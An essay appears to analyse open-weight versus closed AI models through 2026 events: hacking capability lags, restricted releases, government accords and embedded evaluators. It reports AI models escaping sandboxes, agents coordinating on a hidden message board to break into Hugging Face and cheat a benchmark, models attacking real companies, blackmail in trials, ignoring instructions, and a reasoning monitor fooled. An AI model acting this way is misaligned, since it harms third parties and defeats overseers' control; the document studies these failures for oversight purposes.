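In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Weaker hacking skills might have prevented the escape, but they would not have removed K3's tendency to cheat. It is also unclear which documents a developer could delete to stop K3 from resorting to blackmail, which it did in up to 26% of Agarwal's trials on one host.

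O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from what they call propensities, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. They tentatively suggest that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it, and that a propensity, unlike a fact, does not come from a few identifiable documents. The experiments on emergent misalignment fit this explanation, since training on insecure code led models to give alarming answers about unrelated subjects. If the explanation is right, even a perfect filter for dangerous knowledge would contribute little to alignment beyond limiting the damage a model could do.

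### Open technical problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, lists 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment, and the monitoring of models already in circulation.

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*'s biology experiments, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size. Evaluation is a harder problem, because a test of resistance to retraining shows only that the researchers' own attempts failed, and someone with more skill or better data might succeed. An evaluator of a closed model has to assess one system in the form its customers will use, while an evaluator of an open model also has to predict how strangers could modify it and then try to find out what they did.

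### Releasing models in tiers

If safeguards in the weights are incomplete, a developer can limit who receives the weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe the developer has shown it to be. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set the thresholds. A developer could meet them with a "safety case", a structured argument that links a precise claim about the model to evidence. Most models would remain open to everyone, and stricter access tiers would apply to the most capable ones.

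| Tier | Who gets what | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can have the weights | Publish a corrected version and hope people switch |
| Verified download | Approved researchers can have the weights | Stop approving people, and require recipients to delete their copies |
| Sandbox | Approved researchers can test the model but not take the weights | Monitor use, and correct or withdraw the model |
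| No open tier | Most of the world has no access | Everything |

Medical databases such as UK Biobank already use verified access, giving sensitive records only to researchers who accept security rules. Meta took a similar approach with its first LLaMA release, and someone leaked the weights within weeks. The sandbox is less prone to leaks, and alignment researchers could do most of the scrutiny they need there if they could retrain the model and study its internal activity. An independent institute would be a better host than the company whose model is being examined, because the host decides who gets access.

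The main objection is that a tier binds only the developers who accept it. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, so it added protections. DeepSeek's open model R1, updated that May, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but nobody had required DeepSeek to check whether R1 could provide it. The Centre for Future Generations recounts that OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss that summer and trained it to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI's Chinese rivals presented no comparable tests.

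By the formula for the unilateralist's curse, if ten developers can build a certain model and each has a 90% chance of respecting its tier, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%. Partial compliance still helps because it can delay the first unrestricted release. Moonshot's cuts and Z.ai's decision to delay its GLM-5.3 model suggest that Chinese developers will sometimes hold back.

Governments could make tiers compulsory, but a developer in one country could still publish what another country restricts. China took a step towards binding rules in October 2026, when it proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Baptista reports that the draft cites risks to critical infrastructure and core government systems. If China applied such rules to the weights of general-purpose models, they would cover most of the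 world's best open models. However, they would not restrict a model that deceives its users but is poor at hacking.

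## April to December 2026: how much time restricted access bought

Toner's case for adaptation depends on defenders using the time before a dangerous ability spreads. Their chance to do this began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software without human help. According to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), the company withheld the model from sale and started Project Glasswing, which gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. By about the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that was similarly good at building attacks.

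### Project Glasswing

About 50 organisations received the model first. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among them. Axios (2026) reported that, within the American government, the National Security Agency and CAISI had the model but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, did not.

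By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

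It did publish such figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by May 22 | High or critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged them | 6,202 |
| Reviewers checked them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that they were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed them | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them. If the remaining flags are as reliable as those the reviewers checked, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Even if maintainers fixed all 75 in the six weeks after the April announcement, fixing 3,900 at that pace would take about six years.

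Anthropic expected the pace of fixes to rise, because most of its reports were recent and the software industry normally allows 90 days for a fix. But it acknowledged that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow its reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives totals of 1,596 bugs reported and 97 fixed, across all severities.

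Companies repaired their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Much of the defensive work therefore didn't require the restricted model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this left the public relying on the company for evidence of how well its restricted release was working.

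On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this capable. The programme had reached about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those. This share understates the programme's benefit, because a repair by Mozilla protects everyone who installs the new version of Firefox, although a hospital still has to install the repairs that its suppliers send.

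### The June export order and GLM-5.2

In the same June announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within ten days it released Claude Fable 5 with cybersecurity safeguards. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen describe as the same model with those safeguards removed.

Anthropic shut off these two models for everyone after the Commerce Department's export order of June 12. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a government can stop a closed model, since one order to one company was enough. The shutdown also cut off American customers whom the order didn't target and the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the administration was still debating how to release the two models. A security researcher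 told Axios that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate new attacks.

On June 16, four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that as an agent the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that in the government's tests its hacking ability was only similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

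CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for 16 achievements, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%, so someone who had lost access to Anthropic's best models could not replace them with GLM-5.2.

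GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public with safeguards, earned 40.7%. On CAISI's other main hacking test, a set of 285 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. Anthropic's restrictions could therefore keep only some of this ability out of general use, because a competitor was selling a model that was nearly as good at some hacking tasks and at least as good at others.

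### Measuring the lag

To estimate the capability lag, testers find the closed models that score about the same as a new open-weight model and count the months between their releases. AISI did this with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

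The second was a set of simulated computer networks that a model must break into by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few networks.

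CAISI combined results from many tasks into a single scale for models, on which a 400-point gain means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance at some task would have a 91% chance after gaining 400 points. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate the lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

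| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
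| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch's later figure does not show further narrowing, although the two organisations used different tests. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had estimated in June that the United States led China by 6–9 months, slightly longer than most of these measurements.

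A four-month lag in June didn't mean that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in August, and AISI warned against reading it that way. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. AISI also warned against applying its results to other abilities. CAISI's figures support that caution, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking but six months behind in general ability. Nobody has measured a comparable lag for the abilities that matter most to alignment, such as deceiving an examiner.

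### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the joint British and American test published on July 23, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved full control, the ability to run any code, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

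These averages can understate the risk. UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At the $46 that AISI estimated for a full run with GLM-5.2, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. Against a real company, though, the failed attempts might set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert.

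Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, having deliberately trained it through practice to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Maintainers also took about two weeks, on average, to write a patch for a serious bug that Mythos Preview had found, and users then had to install the patch.

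Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, but it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after publication. It then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so more people can afford to run it.

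CAISI's assessment of September 17 found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On September 29, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many competitors to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and one had such a model in less than three. In a test reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Across the tests of these open models, safeguards did little to stop them from helping with hacking.

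Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 first scored only 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2. A less careful institute might have accepted that score and told its government that the model was harmless. Japan's institute checked the records and found that the model had never submitted an attack for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that controlled how their software passed the model's reasoning back to it, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at 5.22, and took full control in seven tasks.

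The second set of runs cost about $680, so many governments could afford to repeat it. Its results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date browser, because the test ran V8 without Chrome's other protections and used known vulnerabilities, some of which the model may have read about in training.

The security company Irregular found direct evidence of such memorisation. In a test where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, its memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular then explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

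This is one of the few findings in these hacking evaluations that concerns alignment, because the model broke the user's clear instruction to get the right answer. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so using memory is not unique to openly released models. Irregular also put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

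### What a shorter lag costs defenders

A simple calculation shows why a few months matter. Suppose that a closed model reveals a flaw, that defenders start work d months later, and that they need F months to repair the flaw everywhere. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after L months, people who use the software are exposed for

max(0, d + F − L) months.

With F set at six months, the result depends heavily on the lag:

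| Lag, L | Exposure if defenders start at once | Exposure if defenders start two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | None | None |
| 7 months | None | 1 month |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |

The six-month figure is invented but plausible. Confirming and reporting a flaw could take one month, maintainers could take three to write a patch, and users could take two to install it. Some software takes much longer to fix, as the slow repair of Heartbleed showed.

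Mythos Preview appeared less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights were released. On these assumptions, Glasswing's first partners would have had a little over a month of exposure, and the organisations that joined in June about three months. The calculation treats attackers as harmless until the open-weight model arrives, although some already had other tools and some could get help from closed models by evading their safeguards.

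Anthropic's restrictions account for only part of those five months, and the rest came from the difficulty of catching up. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April, Z.ai would still have needed time to build a comparable model, though it might have learned something from Mythos Preview's answers. The restrictions mainly kept criminals from using Anthropic's own model until the company had built safeguards for Fable 5, which took about two months.

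In the formula, repairing flaws a month faster helps as much as lengthening the lag by a month. Lawfare published an argument that governments should concentrate on repair because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The emphasis on repair fits the evidence from Glasswing, where finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. But "unwinnable" is too strong, because when repairs take longer than the lag, each month added to the lag removes a month of exposure.

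Repairs also keep a misaligned model from using the same flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but do not correct the model itself.

### The July dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed the industry letter of July 24, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledged that open weights carry risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, that many independent teams will find and repair more vulnerabilities, and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

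Eight of the eleven Glasswing launch partners that Daily Security Review named, including Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, also signed the letter. Their privileged access to Mythos Preview evidently hadn't persuaded them that restricted access was enough. They may also have had commercial reasons for signing, since cheap models that anyone can run increase demand for chips and cloud services.

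Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27, saying that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that a ban that applied to American businesses would do little to stop hackers or terrorists, since few of them operate as legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

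The year's evidence supports the letter's claim that capable models help defenders. Examples include Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel. The claim that more teams will lead to more repairs is weaker. If a thousand new teams send reports to the same overworked volunteers, they will mostly lengthen the queue unless they also write the patches. Open models probably help most when an organisation can repair its own code.

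The single point of failure was also a real problem. An organisation with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could have kept working during the June shut-off, but no order could have stopped that copy if the model had turned out to be dangerous.

The measured lags are consistent with Amodei's statement that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier. But they don't show how much of the catching up was due to distillation, and Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's hacking skill to practice. They also can't be used to test Amodei's point about biology, because the only specific danger they cover is hacking.

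Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests addresses a gap. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 left only four days to act before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after publication. Neither CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nor the joint report on K3 included a test of whether the model deceives honest users, which his alignment tests would presumably cover. He acknowledged that such tests would have to be worldwide to work, and China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because it is also in China's interest.

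Hedlin agreed in September that a ban would be a mistake, mainly because it would leave the rest of the world to use Chinese models. He proposed that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet standards for performance and safety, paying only on delivery. Federal agencies would give preference to secure American open models where they suit the work. Leading developers of closed models could also sell American companies that publish weights the right to distill those models. He thought the United States would negotiate more credibly with China over safety standards if its own open models had to meet them too.

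This plan would do little to stop criminals, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It could do more about misalignment, because a business that wants a reliable model has reason to choose the better-behaved one. Selling distillation rights would also shorten the capability lag, leaving defenders less time to prepare. Hedlin's standards would therefore need to be strict enough to make up for that.

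How much such a plan could achieve depends on which models companies use. A November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

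Those limits wouldn't hinder an attacker any more than the wider ban that Amodei criticised. But they could reduce the damage if a popular model turned out to have a hidden fault, because fewer essential systems would depend on it. The same reasoning applies to a faulty American model, open or closed.

### What the absence of reported attacks can show

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 on October 6. The model's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. Interconnects AI also signed the July letter.

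This is more reassuring if investigators were likely to trace such an attack. Suppose there was a 50% chance that criminals had used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack. If investigators had an 80% chance of tracing one and reporting it by October, the lack of a report lowers that estimate to 17%. If they had a 20% chance, it lowers the estimate only to 44%.

The lower figure seems more realistic. The developer of a closed model can search its customers' requests for signs of misuse, as Anthropic did when it found the fraudulent dating apps. Nobody has such records for a model run on a private computer. The victim of an attack may recover the malicious code without learning which model wrote it, if any did, and investigations often take longer than a month.

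Some evidence suggests that attackers use other open tools. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Japan's AI Safety Institute also cited reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞.

Lambert's observation counts against predictions that publishing such a model would immediately cause a wave of obvious disasters. It doesn't show whether the danger was always small or defenders had repaired enough software in time. Either would be good news, but the difference matters for the next release. Glasswing's head start was unnecessary if the danger was small, but if repairs prevented attacks, a shorter lag next time could have serious consequences.

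A lack of reported incidents is even less informative about misalignment. Anthropic discovered its own models' attacks on outside systems by searching its transcripts. A company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers may not keep transcripts, and if it does, it has little reason to search them or publish what it finds.

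## July to December 2026: overseeing a few closed companies

The leading closed developers keep records of what their models do, and are few enough for a government to deal with each one. Supporters of concentration expect these advantages to make oversight work. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The following months tested how well the companies and the American government could find, stop and explain such failures.

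### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it never meant to release. The models practised by trial and error in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to keep most agents off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the later break-in to one of these models, Internal Model 1.

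On May 12 an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking whether other agents had found a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, and the server became their message board. Two weeks later an agent used the same server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server, and the leaders who handled this security problem didn't know about the message board. Security staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. By July 8 the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

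In the evaluation, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 10 and 12, they used exposed login details and previously unknown flaws to get into its servers and obtained some private data. Over the next week, they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

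This was misalignment, since nobody had asked for an attack on a real company. Some agents understood what they were doing. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and another called the activity unethical and took no part. A third hesitated, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. The attack was also pointless, because most agents already had the hidden text and OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had found it, although they believed it would.

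Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in, and the company announced it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

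OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, eight days after its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The company linked the two the next day and admitted its part on July 21.

### Two readings of the case

This is a nearly ideal example for supporters of wide access. OpenAI had all the records and the people to read them, yet it overlooked signs of trouble for more than seven weeks. An outside company caught the break-in and used an open-weight model to investigate it. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said, "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Delangue has a commercial interest in this view because his company earns its money from open models, but the sequence of events supports it.

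The security side can point to OpenAI's response. The company deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and cut off its own researchers' access to it, which nobody could have done to a model whose weights were public. It also paused trial-and-error training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI found that its existing monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems if it had switched them on for these tests. It now requires the monitors whenever models of this strength use tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

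The open model played a limited part in the case. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack after its monitoring system had already detected it, and a closed model without the refusals could probably have done the same work. Hugging Face wrote that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

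OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. Organisations that enrol in time would avoid the problem of refusals, but they would still have to send their attack logs, including any passwords in them, to an outside company. In July, Hugging Face could have sent evidence of the break-in to the company whose models had carried it out. An open-weight model avoids this difficulty, though it doesn't have to be a frontier model.

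The public also learned about the failure slowly. OpenAI's July 21 statement described a "highly isolated environment" and credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. The company did not reveal until its August report that a team had seen warning signs in May. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and others in the industry pressed the company hard in July to publish its side of the story. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI had agreed to the investigation and had a strong reason to, because the victim had already gone public.

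### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, and it later found a fourth. All four happened during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection.

| Model | What it did | What it made of the evidence that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and entered a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation |
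| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Thought it was using a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |

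The internal model stopped, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the model usually continued the attack when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the episode.

One partner, the security company Irregular, had built all four exercises, so the same kind of configuration mistake could expose several models. Critics of concentration call this a single point of failure. Separate suppliers might also have made mistakes, but probably not the same one each time.

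The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when its staff were gathering transcripts for METR's investigation. Preparing for outside inspection had therefore uncovered a serious failure before the inspectors had read anything. The agreement initially gave METR eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary.

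Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens did so reliably. A monitor that looks for sabotage by reading the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the episode as a simulation based on that reasoning. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Still, Anthropic had complete access to the model and misjudged it before release.

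Outside testers can also have accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Each additional organisation that tests a powerful model without its safeguards adds another place where the model can escape, even if the organisation never receives the weights.

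### What a government can do with six companies

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met all six companies and agreed on dates. Such a meeting would be much harder to hold if hundreds of companies could train frontier models.

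By December 31 each company must set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The accord addresses alignment much more directly than the chip export rules, which never required anyone to test a model.

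The accord's weakness is enforcement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports a year later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the agreement legally binding.

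Earlier in the year, outsiders had examined models mostly through short visits or tests before release. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually generous access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But the assessment period ended on March 16, before OpenAI had begun training the model that attacked Hugging Face.

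Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model just before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face case, which arose earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, such as which activities the monitors cover. In the July case, for example, even a perfect examination of Internal Model 1 would not have shown OpenAI that its monitors were off. Evaluators can find such gaps only by working inside the company while it trains and uses its models.

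### METR inside Anthropic

In October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they assess. It also explains that some of the evidence could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so the company doesn't simply publish it.

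METR had started work at Anthropic in August. Its first major assessment measured how quickly the company was improving its models with AI's help. This matters for alignment because faster progress leaves less time to examine each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

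The work turned up a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The gap is small, but the public learned of it only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

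METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the speed estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern if races are dangerous, as Bostrom and Armstrong argued. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's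 policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Outsiders can repeat a test on published weights, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's assessment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look at training, testing and the use of models inside the company. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation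 and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These are all questions about alignment, and answering most of them requires information that an open-weight release leaves out. Someone who downloads a model can't see how its behaviour changed during training or what it did while assisting the company's engineers.

| Right | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
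|---|---|---|
| To see | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Material within a scope agreed for each assessor |
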